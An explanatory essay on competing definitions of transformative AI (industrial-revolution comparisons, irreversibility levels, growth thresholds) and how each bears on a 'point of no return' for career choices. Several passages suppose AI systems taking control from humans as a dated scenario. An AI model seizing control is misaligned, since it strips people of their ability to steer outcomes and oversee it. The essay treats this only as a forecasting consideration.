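# Definitions of transformative AI and the point of no return for planning

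## What a date for transformative AI is used for

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not specify what kind of system would cause these effects. Forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive, usually as a median year or a probability by some year, and people who work on AI risk call these estimates "timelines". Funders, officials and individuals use them to decide what to do and how soon. But forecasters use "transformative AI" to mean several different events, which could happen years apart, and a given decision may depend on only one of them.

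The best career choice can depend on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose a 24-year-old who wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI has two offers. One is a six-year doctorate, which would make her a much better researcher, but she would contribute little until she finished. The other is a job at an organisation that already works on the problem, where she would be useful within weeks. If she has thirty years in which to make a difference, the doctorate would take a fifth of that time and may well be worth it, but if she has only five, she would graduate a year too late.

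In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in AI at the University of Amsterdam describes facing roughly this choice. The student had planned on a PhD and then a research post at a safety organisation. But recent progress had moved their estimate of the chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years to about 50 percent, and they were now considering becoming an engineer instead.

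Career advisers have drawn a similar connection. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that readers consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", the time before their work does any good, whatever cause they work on. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do.) As an example of a short horizon, the organisation's primer *Why AGI could be here soon* recommends that people with some work experience typically spend 20 to 200 hours (at most five working weeks) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs.

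*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues, however, that how well a person suits a particular PhD matters more than any median forecast, partly because the forecasts are so uncertain. That seems right for anyone who would clearly do better at one of the two options. The Amsterdam student's median estimate of 15 years also leaves even odds that human-level AI takes longer, and some chance that it arrives before the thesis is finished. But when both options suit someone about equally well, much of the decision still depends on timing.

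It is less obvious which date she should look up. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo starts from the usual reasoning that if timelines are short, career plans that take years to produce results are a bad idea, because by then it may already be too late. This reasoning works only if the forecast date is also the date at which acting stops helping. Suppose the 24-year-old starts her doctorate in 2027, finishes in 2033, and reads a forecast that puts transformative AI in 2036. That forecast could describe any of three cases. If AI systems take control from humans in 2036, she has three working years. If economic growth jumps in 2036 but companies and governments have made the choices that matter by 2031, she graduates two years too late. If growth jumps in 2036 and people go on reshaping the results for another two decades, she has more than twenty years and the doctorate looks fine.

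She needs a date for what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, after which she and people like her have lost most of their present ability to change the outcome. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, gives related advice in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He encourages people to ask when their own impact will peak, under varying assumptions, and to worry less about exactly when AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at essentially all cognitive work) will arrive. The answer will differ from person to person, since a senior official who can already shape a regulation has most of her influence now, while a first-year student may have very little for years. But both still need some view of when the chance to influence the outcome will end.

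### Four events that one forecast can blur

The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI uses one date for three different things. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, gives Ord's median as 2038. In Wiblin's summary, the forecast is for AI that is capable of taking over the world, at least doubles scientific progress, and represents the deadline for alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). A system could be capable of taking over the world while sitting unused in a data centre. Scientific progress would double only once laboratories had put the system to work and got results. The deadline for alignment concerns what people can still accomplish. Ord may have good reasons to expect all three at about the same time, but the definition does not imply that they will coincide. Someone who expects them to come years apart could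 not say whether 2038 was early or late.

It helps to separate four events:

- **Capability:** a system exists that can do the work in question, perhaps inside a single company.
- **Wide use:** firms, governments and households rely on it routinely.
- **Visible change:** the economy or society looks different, in the statistics or in daily life.
- **Loss of steering:** people can no longer do much to alter how things turn out.

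A capability has to exist before people can use it. Visible change mostly follows use, but it can come earlier if investors spend heavily on a technology before many people have adopted it. Something like this was happening in late 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reported in its December outlook that the AI investment boom had lifted world growth. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the same outlook described intensive use of AI at work as still low, with fewer than 10 percent of individuals using it every day and most firms that had adopted it yet to reorganise their business processes around it.

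The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, found no sign of widespread job displacement. Few firms said that AI had played a major role in cutting staff, although the risk appeared larger for early-career and low-skilled workers. The surveys cover only present effects, so they don't rule out much larger ones later. In October 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami" and estimated that AI would over time augment, downgrade or eliminate around 40 percent of jobs worldwide.

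Rodriguez and Cox, summarising another 80,000 Hours interview, report the view that even if AI froze at today's capabilities, the world would still go through a transformation on the scale of the internet over the following 20 years. If so, visible change would continue for two decades after a capability arrived, and a forecaster who wants to date the transformation would have to pick a year within that period. That choice could move the forecast by more than most disagreements about the technology would.

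A related term is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having large effects to far exceeding human ability. People disagree about how fast it would be, with guesses ranging from days to many years. The four events could be spread over much of a career in a slow takeoff, but in a very fast one they might fall so close together that the distinctions between them would hardly matter for planning.

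Loss of steering could come early, if a few decisions made before most people notice any change determine the rest, or it could come late or never. The interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise concerns a scenario called Plan A, in which AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at systems that outdo top human experts. Economic growth in the scenario reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Nations then hold growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading the right to use computing power, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. By economic measures the transformation has happened, yet governments still set its pace, and a researcher who graduated in 2033 would still have plenty to do. The scenario is not evidence that events will go this way, but it shows that enormous visible change and continued human control can coexist without contradiction.

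### Measuring the visible change

Visible change is the easiest of the four events to quantify, so many forecasts refer to economic growth. They usually use gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services produced in the world in a year. GWP growth here is adjusted for inflation.

A second measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. An economy can grow by adding workers and machines or by getting more out of the ones it has, and TFP growth measures the second. When a company builds a data centre, its spending on chips and concrete adds to GWP straight away, but TFP rises only if the finished data centre helps the economy produce more from the same labour and capital. The investment boom of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI has made the world more productive.

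Growth rates are hard to picture, and forecasters often convert them into doubling times. If GWP grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*T*. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. The right-hand column below shows how far the economy would grow during a six-year doctorate.

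| Growth a year | Time to double | Size after six years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1.8 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 3.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 4.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 64 |

The formula assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate were rising, the doubling would come sooner than the starting rate implies. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at 3 percent but is inaccurate at the rates that matter here. At 100 percent, it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

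World growth is now close to the top row. The OECD's December 2026 outlook projected growth of 3.2 percent for 2026 and 3.3 percent for both 2027 and 2028 (Xinhua). At 3.2 percent, GWP doubles in about 22 years. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was slightly lower, at 3.1 percent (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

Forecasters of transformative AI have in mind growth rates much further down the table. Kokotajlo mentions a four-year doubling of GWP as a classic milestone, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year. "Explosive growth", another common threshold, usually means 20 to 30 percent a year or more. Plan A's 85 percent would double the economy in a little under 14 months.

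Mainstream expectations of AI's effect on growth fall far short of a four-year doubling of the world economy. The OECD estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Even if world growth rose by the full 0.6 points, from 3.2 to 3.8 percent, the economy would take 18 to 19 years to double instead of 22. That would still be a large gain by the standards of economic policy.

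Growth statistics also have a weakness as a warning signal, because GWP combines AI's effects with everything else in the world economy. By the IMF's figures, growth slowed from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026 despite an AI boom, which the IMF said was offsetting damage from sharply higher oil and gas prices. A war or an energy shock can easily hide an effect of half a point, though not a growth rate of 20 percent. Someone who waited for growth figures to confirm that transformative AI was on its way might therefore wait until quite late.

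How much that delay matters depends on when people lose the ability to steer. GWP and TFP do not measure this, and AGI and superintelligence do not settle it because both terms describe what a system can do. So for any forecast she reads, the 24-year-old with two offers has to ask which of the four events its definition of transformative AI refers to, and whether people lose that ability before, during or after that event.

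## Definitions by comparison with the industrial revolution and by irreversible change

The comparison between transformative AI and the industrial revolution comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 it was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and it needed a term for the kind of AI it had in mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The rough one covers AI that sets off a change comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky chose those two events by asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether progress in AI could compare with them.

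Because the rough definition leaves a lot of room for judgment, he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if at least one of these conditions holds:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people.
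- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The jobs condition is the easiest to apply. It concerns capability and price, so a forecaster could in principle check it by testing systems on a list of 2016 jobs, even if no employer had yet replaced anyone. Fixing the list at 2016 also keeps the standard from shifting as AI changes wages. If AI took over translation and translators' pay collapsed, a measure based on current wages would give translation less weight because AI had succeeded at it. The condition about AI scientists also concerns capability, but it is harder to check because it depends on what a system's inventions go on to do, which historians might settle only decades later. The condition about surveillance and weapons is closer to visible change, since the technology has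 to be capable of driving a transition by itself.

Even within the jobs condition, the two thresholds could be years apart. Pay is very unequal around the world, so the best-paid workers earn half of all wages while making up far less than half of the workforce. AI that could do only well-paid office work might pass the wage threshold long before AI could do most jobs.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. If AI could do most 2016 jobs cheaply but laws kept firms from using it, it would meet the detailed definition without causing the transition that the rough one requires. If AI made human scientists vastly more productive without being able to replace them, and their discoveries set off a new industrial revolution, it would meet the rough definition but arguably fail the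 detailed one.

Neither definition requires AI to resemble a human mind or to match the full range of human abilities. AGI, superintelligence and "high-level machine intelligence" are more demanding standards. Karnofsky uses the last term for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He expected that a system meeting any of these standards would very likely count as transformative too. In a footnote to his Open Philanthropy post, he makes an exception for a system that costs more than the workers it could replace. He considered this exception minor because computing tends to get cheaper fairly quickly.

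But a system could be transformative and fall well short of these standards. It might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, while being poor at most other things. Karnofsky wanted the definition to include such systems partly because their benefits and risks could deserve attention even if they differ from those of superintelligence. His forecast also relied on there being many routes to transformative AI, only some of which involve reproducing most of what a human brain does.

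Karnofsky based that forecast on the detailed definition and gave a probability of at least 10 percent within 20 years (by 2036). A reader who remembers only the comparison with the industrial revolution could easily take it as a 10 percent chance that by 2036 the world will have changed as much as it did through industrialisation, which is a much stronger claim than he made.

### How large the change is, and when it is locked in

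Readers have also made the opposite mistake of imagining too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far smaller change. To show the scale intended, he charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. The change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death and the two world wars.

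Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* gives the figures. Before industrialisation, average life expectancy worldwide varied by perhaps five years, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World output per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, and by 2000 it was 6,539. The productivity gains that the OECD thinks AI could bring are far more modest. (Some later definitions replace the historical comparison with a growth rate, usually about ten times today's.)

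Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that he means there is a decent chance that developments in AI will have more or less "locked in" effects on this scale within the next few decades, not necessarily that the effects will have happened by then. He compares this to 1810, by which time the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, although most of it was still to come.

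Someone living in 1810 would have had trouble noticing the industrial revolution. The economist N. F. R. Crafts, quoted on the economics website Econlib, estimated that British income per person rose only from about $400 in 1760 to $430 in 1800 and $500 in 1830, then jumped to $800 in 1860, in 1970 US dollars. Growth took longer to speed up in the world as a whole. If world output per person was 200 in 1800, it doubled about five times over the next two centuries, and fewer than two of those doublings had happened by 1900.

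However, Muehlhauser offers the year 1810 only as an illustration and does not argue for it. He also describes the common view that the industrial revolution was the main cause of these changes as "quite plausibly wrong". Nobody can test whether a different war or a different government in 1820 would have stopped industrialisation.

On Muehlhauser's reading, though, a forecast of transformative AI is close to a forecast of lock-in, when a future outcome has become very hard to alter even if most of it has not yet happened. If the 24-year-old finishes her doctorate in 2033 and the forecast is for 2036, she would have three years after finishing before an enormous change became more or less certain. The change might take decades to show up in growth figures, and waiting for them would be like waiting until 1860 to form a view about industrialisation in Britain.

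This reading relies on the assumption that once AI can do the work, the transition will follow almost regardless of what people do. Karnofsky's detailed definition does not include this assumption. Competition between firms and between countries gives some reason to believe it, but governments could in principle keep AI that meets the jobs condition off the market, or ration the computing power it needs, as nations do in the Plan A scenario. If they managed this for several years, the capability would arrive well before lock-in, and a forecast based on the detailed definition would put lock-in too early.

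### Three levels of irreversible change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to make the term more precise by looking at technologies that historians and economists already call transformative. They suggest that electricity, nuclear weapons and steam-powered industry, which changed the world on very different scales, all brought practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available. They say "practically" because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory.

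A technology can become irreversible because people depend on it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that trying to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, for example by disrupting healthcare and international trade. A technology can also become irreversible by changing incentives, as nuclear weapons did for rival great powers. Once states know how to build them, each has to plan for the possibility that others will.

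Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of irreversible change by breadth (how many aspects of life the change affects) and extremity (how large the effects are for their time).

| Level | Practically irreversible change that is... | Historical analogue | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | nuclear weapons' effect on warfare | widespread surveillance, drone swarms |
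| Transformative | broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | electricity, the internal combustion engine | software that people can talk to, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | broad, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends once thought irreversible | the agricultural and industrial revolutions | systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

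Karnofsky's transformative AI is therefore "radically transformative" in this scheme, while plain "transformative AI" only has to match the impact of electricity. The difference greatly affects forecasts. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that transformative AI in their sense would arrive within the next decade, but noted that many people believed radically transformative AI was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible.

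The levels work less well for someone whose main concern is catastrophe. They are based first on breadth, and extremity only separates the top level from the middle one, so a narrow but extreme change has no level of its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that breadth and extremity need not go together, but say they focus on examples where they do. They also accept that autonomous weapons could have much wider effects than their scheme suggests if the weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers. For the 24-year-old, a "narrowly" transformative weapon could matter as much as anything at the top level.

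The levels also do not have to arrive in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead directly to any broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a sudden technical leap could bring radical effects without smaller ones coming first as a warning.

At every level, the definition covers AI with the *potential* to lead to irreversible change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose that word because nobody can be certain in advance how a given system will affect society. When they wrote, any government with enough money could already use AI for large-scale surveillance. They thought that whether this would permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent depended more on politics than on technology. AI could therefore count as narrowly transformative for years while people could still prevent the change it might cause.

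### Three other uses of the term

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare Karnofsky's definition with three others from 2018 and 2019, and find all four somewhat ambiguous. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) defines transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He explains in a footnote that he means changes larger than the reorganisation of an industry but smaller than those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, for which he reserves the term "revolutionary impacts".

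He admits that a broader concept could distract researchers from the most important effects. But it also keeps them alert to developments that look minor at first, as the first domesticated plants and steam engines would have to most people. Even inventors can misjudge what is coming. Dafoe recalls that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers built their aeroplane.

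Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, cites a presentation by Dafoe for the term but uses it differently. He places transformative AI somewhere in the middle of a scale from narrow AI, such as a program that plays only Go, to superintelligence, regardless of how much it affects the world. A general-purpose chatbot that changes very little arguably qualifies, while a superintelligence that remade the world economy would be too capable to qualify. Karnofsky's definitions would exclude the chatbot and include the superintelligence.

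Zhang and Dafoe's definition in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is much closer to Karnofsky's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote it as covering advanced systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". The word "long-term" separates when the AI arrives from when its effects do, much as Muehlhauser's footnote does.

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults to forecast high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54 percent chance by 2028. Asking about a capability makes sense in a survey because it is hard to name the year in which a technology's long-term impacts will have become profound. But the forecast is little help in predicting when those impacts will arrive.

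Forecasters who agreed completely about the future could thus publish very different dates for "transformative AI", depending on the definition they used. Under Horowitz's definition, the date might be a year that has already passed. Under Dafoe's, it might be the year in which AI could first upset the military balance, and under Karnofsky's, a later year.

### Preventing a change and steering it

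If a transformation is by definition irreversible, it may seem to follow that the point of no return cannot come after it. The argument would go like this:

1. Once a transformation has happened, no motivated group can undo it.
2. So anyone who wants to avoid the transformation has to act before it has happened.
3. So the point of no return comes no later than the transformation.

For people who want to prevent the change altogether, the argument is sound but gives only a latest possible date for prevention. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone apply the term "practically irreversible" to changes that have already occurred, so the term does not establish when prevention stopped being possible. If Muehlhauser's guess about 1810 is roughly right, anyone hoping to stop industrialisation ran out of time decades before most of its effects appeared. A lone researcher would usually run out of options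 sooner than a government.

The limit also applies to the transformation, not to the arrival of the AI that causes it. The research group Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". It stresses that the date such AI is developed is not the date it transforms society, although the gap may be short. Suppose developers finish such a system in 2030 and society has changed irreversibly by 2036. People might still be able to prevent the change in 2033, three years after transformative AI arrived.

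The argument fails for people who want to steer the change, because its last step treats the outcome as a single yes-or-no question. By the middle of the twentieth century nobody could have abolished electricity in Britain. Yet Parliament nationalised the electricity industry in 1947 and privatised it about four decades later, and governments regulated it throughout. Someone who cared about who owned the power stations, or what poor households paid, still had decades of useful work to do. Similarly, even if industrialisation was locked in by 1810, Parliament could still set up a factory inspectorate in 1833.

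Military history offers similar cases. Horowitz argues, from decades of research, that a technology's effect on world politics depends much more on how governments and organisations choose to use it than on the technology itself. The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first valued it mainly for launching planes to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies changed naval warfare by using carriers as mobile airfields. Horowitz allows that nuclear weapons are arguably an exception because of their unique destructive power, though states have negotiated treaties to limit how many countries have even these.

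Steering a technology can also become impossible, sometimes early and over matters that nobody thought important. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the QWERTY keyboard, which dates to an 1878 typewriter patent, as an example of lock-in, since many people now consider the layout inferior but it is very unlikely to change. People have redesigned almost everything else about writing machines since then. Some features can therefore become fixed while others stay open to change for a century or more, and it is hard to predict which.

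How much people can still steer events after an irreversible change depends on the kind of change. In one of Convergence Analysis's examples of transformative AI, AI with narrow abilities revolutionises energy production and ends scarcity. People could then go on arguing for generations about how to share the gains. In another, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and maintain an extremely stable regime. Almost everyone outside the regime would lose the ability to steer events at about the same time as they lost the ability to prevent the change. Because both examples meet the definition, a date for transformative AI doesn't settle whether people could still do anything useful afterwards.

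Powerful AI might even make it possible to reverse some changes that had seemed practically permanent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that radically transformative AI could undo entrenched inequalities left by colonialism, though it could also strengthen them. Whether a change is practically irreversible depends on people's knowledge and resources, and advanced AI could greatly increase both, though perhaps only for whoever controls it.

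The 24-year-old probably wants to prevent particular versions of the transformation, such as one in which AI systems take control from humans, rather than stop AI from transforming the economy at all. The date that matters to her is when one of those versions becomes irreversible, which could be well before the economy changes or long afterwards.

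## Definitions by the rate of economic growth

In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the growth of gross world product (GWP) to define transformative AI numerically. She needed a number to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, and the comparison with the industrial revolution doesn't give forecasters one they can check.

By Cotra's rough figures, GWP grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850, so the industrial revolution made the world economy grow about ten times faster. GWP now grows by 2 to 3 percent a year, and a change of the same size today would raise that to 20 to 30 percent. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she started from an economy that doubles every 25 years, or grows by about 2.8 percent a year. At ten times that rate, it would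 double in less than three years.

Cotra compares growth rates by their ratio rather than their difference. The industrial revolution added only 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and adding the same amount to today's 3 percent would give 3.9 percent, which few people would call a second industrial revolution. Ratios seem better because they track how quickly the economy changes. An economy takes almost 700 years to double at 0.1 percent annual growth and about 70 at 1 percent.

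The factor of ten also depends on estimates of growth before 1700, which are uncertain. Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson uses a series in which GWP growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900 (*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, 2021). If the pre-industrial rate were 0.3 percent and the rate after 1850 were 1 percent, growth would have roughly tripled, and an equivalent acceleration today would raise it to about 10 percent. But comparing 1400 with the early twentieth century in the same series gives a factor of ten again. The range of 20 to 30 percent is a reasonable translation of "comparable to the industrial revolution", though others are possible.

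### Potential growth and observed growth

Cotra defines AI as transformative if it would raise growth to 20 to 30 percent a year, assuming that people used it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". This conditional growth definition concerns what AI could do to the economy, whether or not people actually use it that widely. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she similarly spoke of systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration.

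Suppose a company finishes a system in 2036 that can do most office work for a tenth of what it costs now. Hospitals take years to approve it, several governments keep it out of law and finance, and most firms have yet to reorganise around it. Gross world product grows by an ordinary 3.5 percent that year. If full use would have pushed growth past 20 percent, transformative AI has still arrived by Cotra's definition. Observed growth might reach 20 percent in 2045, or never. Someone who reads a forecast for 2036 therefore needs to know whether the forecaster meant potential or observed growth.

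People who repeat the definition sometimes leave out the condition. Davidson, for example, describes Cotra's transformative AI as AI that "drives" GWP to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year. He reasons that strong evidence for growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. That follows if the definition requires observed growth, but it doesn't quite follow under Cotra's wording, because growth could stay at 3 percent if a transformative system existed but people made little use of it.

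The condition makes the definition less sensitive to slow adoption, but also much harder to check. No statistical agency publishes hypothetical growth rates, so economists would have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every firm that could profit from the system used it, and they could reasonably disagree. It is unclear, for instance, whether a system that a government has banned would meet the definition, since no firm that obeys the law could profit from it. It is also unclear how many computer chips to assume are available if universal use would require ten times as many as exist.

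### Other growth thresholds

Most other growth definitions depend on the growth that actually occurs. Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, a threshold equal to the top of Cotra's range.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI, defines explosive growth more carefully, as a year in which real GWP exceeds 130 percent of its maximum in all previous years. Using the previous maximum excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut GWP from 100 to 60 and it rebounded to 81 the next year, it would have grown by 35 percent, but that year would not count because GWP would have to exceed 130.

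However, a single year of fast growth is enough to meet this definition. Erdil and Besiroglu consider several routes to explosive growth, including a burst of automation that lifts output to a higher level, after which growth could slow again. An economy that grew by 31 percent in one year and then returned to 3 percent would qualify, even though it would have changed far less than the world did through industrialisation.

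A one-year doubling of GWP, which requires growth of 100 percent, is a much higher bar. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, used it in a test of takeoff speed. He counts takeoff as slow if GWP completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. The test concerns the order of these two events, so it does not give a date for transformative AI. It is meant to show whether the world would see a period of very fast but still somewhat manageable growth before growth became even faster.

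*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) proposes a threshold based on total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that it defines transformative AI as AI that increases TFP growth by at least three to five times the historical averages. This gives a range of thresholds, since "at least three" and "at least five" are different tests. A forecaster would also have to choose a historical period for comparison and look for sustained growth, because TFP growth varies from year to year and one good year after a recession would show little.

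Even the bottom of this range is well above recent changes in growth. In an August 2026 analysis of the recent acceleration in US productivity, the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank, considered a sustained rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. That is an increase of a little under half, whereas tripling the rate would bring it to 4.5 percent.

The same analysis shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI caused a change in growth. The acceleration began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, around the time the pandemic brought a surge in new businesses and people changing jobs. By 2025, AI investment was large enough to stand out in national statistics, so AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration. A tenfold acceleration would be much harder to explain without AI, but AI might still be one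 of several necessary causes. A definition that requires AI to cause the growth therefore needs a rule for dividing credit among them.

Some economists use "transformative" more loosely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. The paper describes these effects as transformative, but growth of 15 percent, which would double an economy in about five years, is below Cotra's range, so the scenario would not meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

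### Several dates from one path

The table gives an invented example of how far apart these thresholds can be. GWP growth starts at 3 percent, and from year 3 the growth rate rises by about half each year.

| Year | Growth | GWP (year 0 = 100) | GWP compared with four years earlier | Threshold first met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | | |
| 2 | 4% | 107 | | |
| 3 | 6% | 114 | | |
| 4 | 9% | 124 | 1.24 times | three times the starting rate |
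| 5 | 14% | 141 | 1.37 times | |
| 6 | 21% | 171 | 1.59 times | 20 percent a year |
| 7 | 32% | 225 | 1.98 times | 30 percent a year |
| 8 | 48% | 334 | 2.69 times | four-year doubling |
| 9 | 72% | 574 | 4.07 times | |
| 10 | 108% | 1,193 | 6.99 times | one-year doubling |

Forecasters who all expected exactly this path could still give dates six years apart, depending on which definition they used. If the 24-year-old began her doctorate at the end of year 4, when growth had just tripled, she would finish it at the end of year 10, when GWP had just doubled within a single year for the first time. By then the economy would be almost ten times as large as when she started.

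GWP first completes a four-year doubling at the end of year 8. Steady growth of 20 percent would double GWP in under four years, but growth passes 20 percent only in year 6, and the four years to the end of year 7 include slower growth. GWP just misses doubling over that period, so a small revision to the statistics could bring the date forward by a year. The first one-year doubling begins at the end of year 9, after the four-year doubling has finished, so this path counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

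If GWP grew by 3 percent a year for nine years and then by 110 percent in the tenth, that would count as a fast takeoff. Annual growth would pass the 20 percent, 30 percent and one-year doubling thresholds in the same year, so a forecast would be the same whichever threshold it used. The definitions diverge most when growth accelerates gradually.

The table omits Cotra's own criterion because nobody could tell from observed growth when AI first met it. Such AI might appear in year 6, when growth passes 20 percent, or as early as year 2, when firms have barely started to use it.

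The year-4 date is only a stand-in for the TFP threshold, because the table shows output and TFP is something else. A standard formula connects them:

GWP growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour)

RAND, an American research institute, similarly divides labour productivity growth into better-skilled labour, more capital for each worker, and TFP. The same GWP growth can fall short of the threshold or go well past it, depending on how fast capital grows. Suppose that capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent. In year 1, GWP grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. Capital and labour account for 1.8 points of GWP growth, which leaves 1.2 for TFP. In year 4, GWP grows by 9 percent and labour still grows by 1 percent. If a rush to build data centres and robots has raised capital growth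 to 15 percent, capital and labour account for 6.6 points and TFP for 2.4. TFP growth has only doubled and is still some way short of the threshold. If capital still grows by 3 percent, TFP growth is 7.2 percent, which is six times its starting rate and well past the threshold.

### What growth figures miss

All of these tests except Cotra's use official statistics, which could record many of AI's effects poorly. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that conventional statistics show a transformation "only with long lags", because agencies first have to update their classifications, surveys and even concepts.

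Measured output can miss some of AI's benefits because many people use it for free. Coyle and Poquiz report that about 15.5 million of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service in May 2025. The great majority paid nothing, and national accounts do not explicitly record what households gain from a free service. If a free chatbot helps someone fix a boiler or write a complaint to a landlord, that person's life may improve while measured output stays the same. Measured output may even fall if the person would otherwise have paid a plumber or a solicitor. Korinek and colleagues leave AI's use in household production out of their scenarios, noting that it lies largely outside GDP.

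Growth statistics can also miss improvements in quality. To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which has to account for changes in quality. If an AI subscription stays at $20 a month but the system can do twice as much in the second year, a perfect index would fall sharply and measured output would rise to match. If the index missed the improvement, the statistics would show no growth. AI systems often improve without any change in price, so these errors could be large.

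Coyle and Poquiz also point out that output figures can record the results of a transformation without showing that production has changed. They imagine official input and output tables from the early industrial revolution. The tables would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see the rise of the factory system. Similarly, a drug company today might keep buying legal and accounting services as before while AI changed how everyone involved worked.

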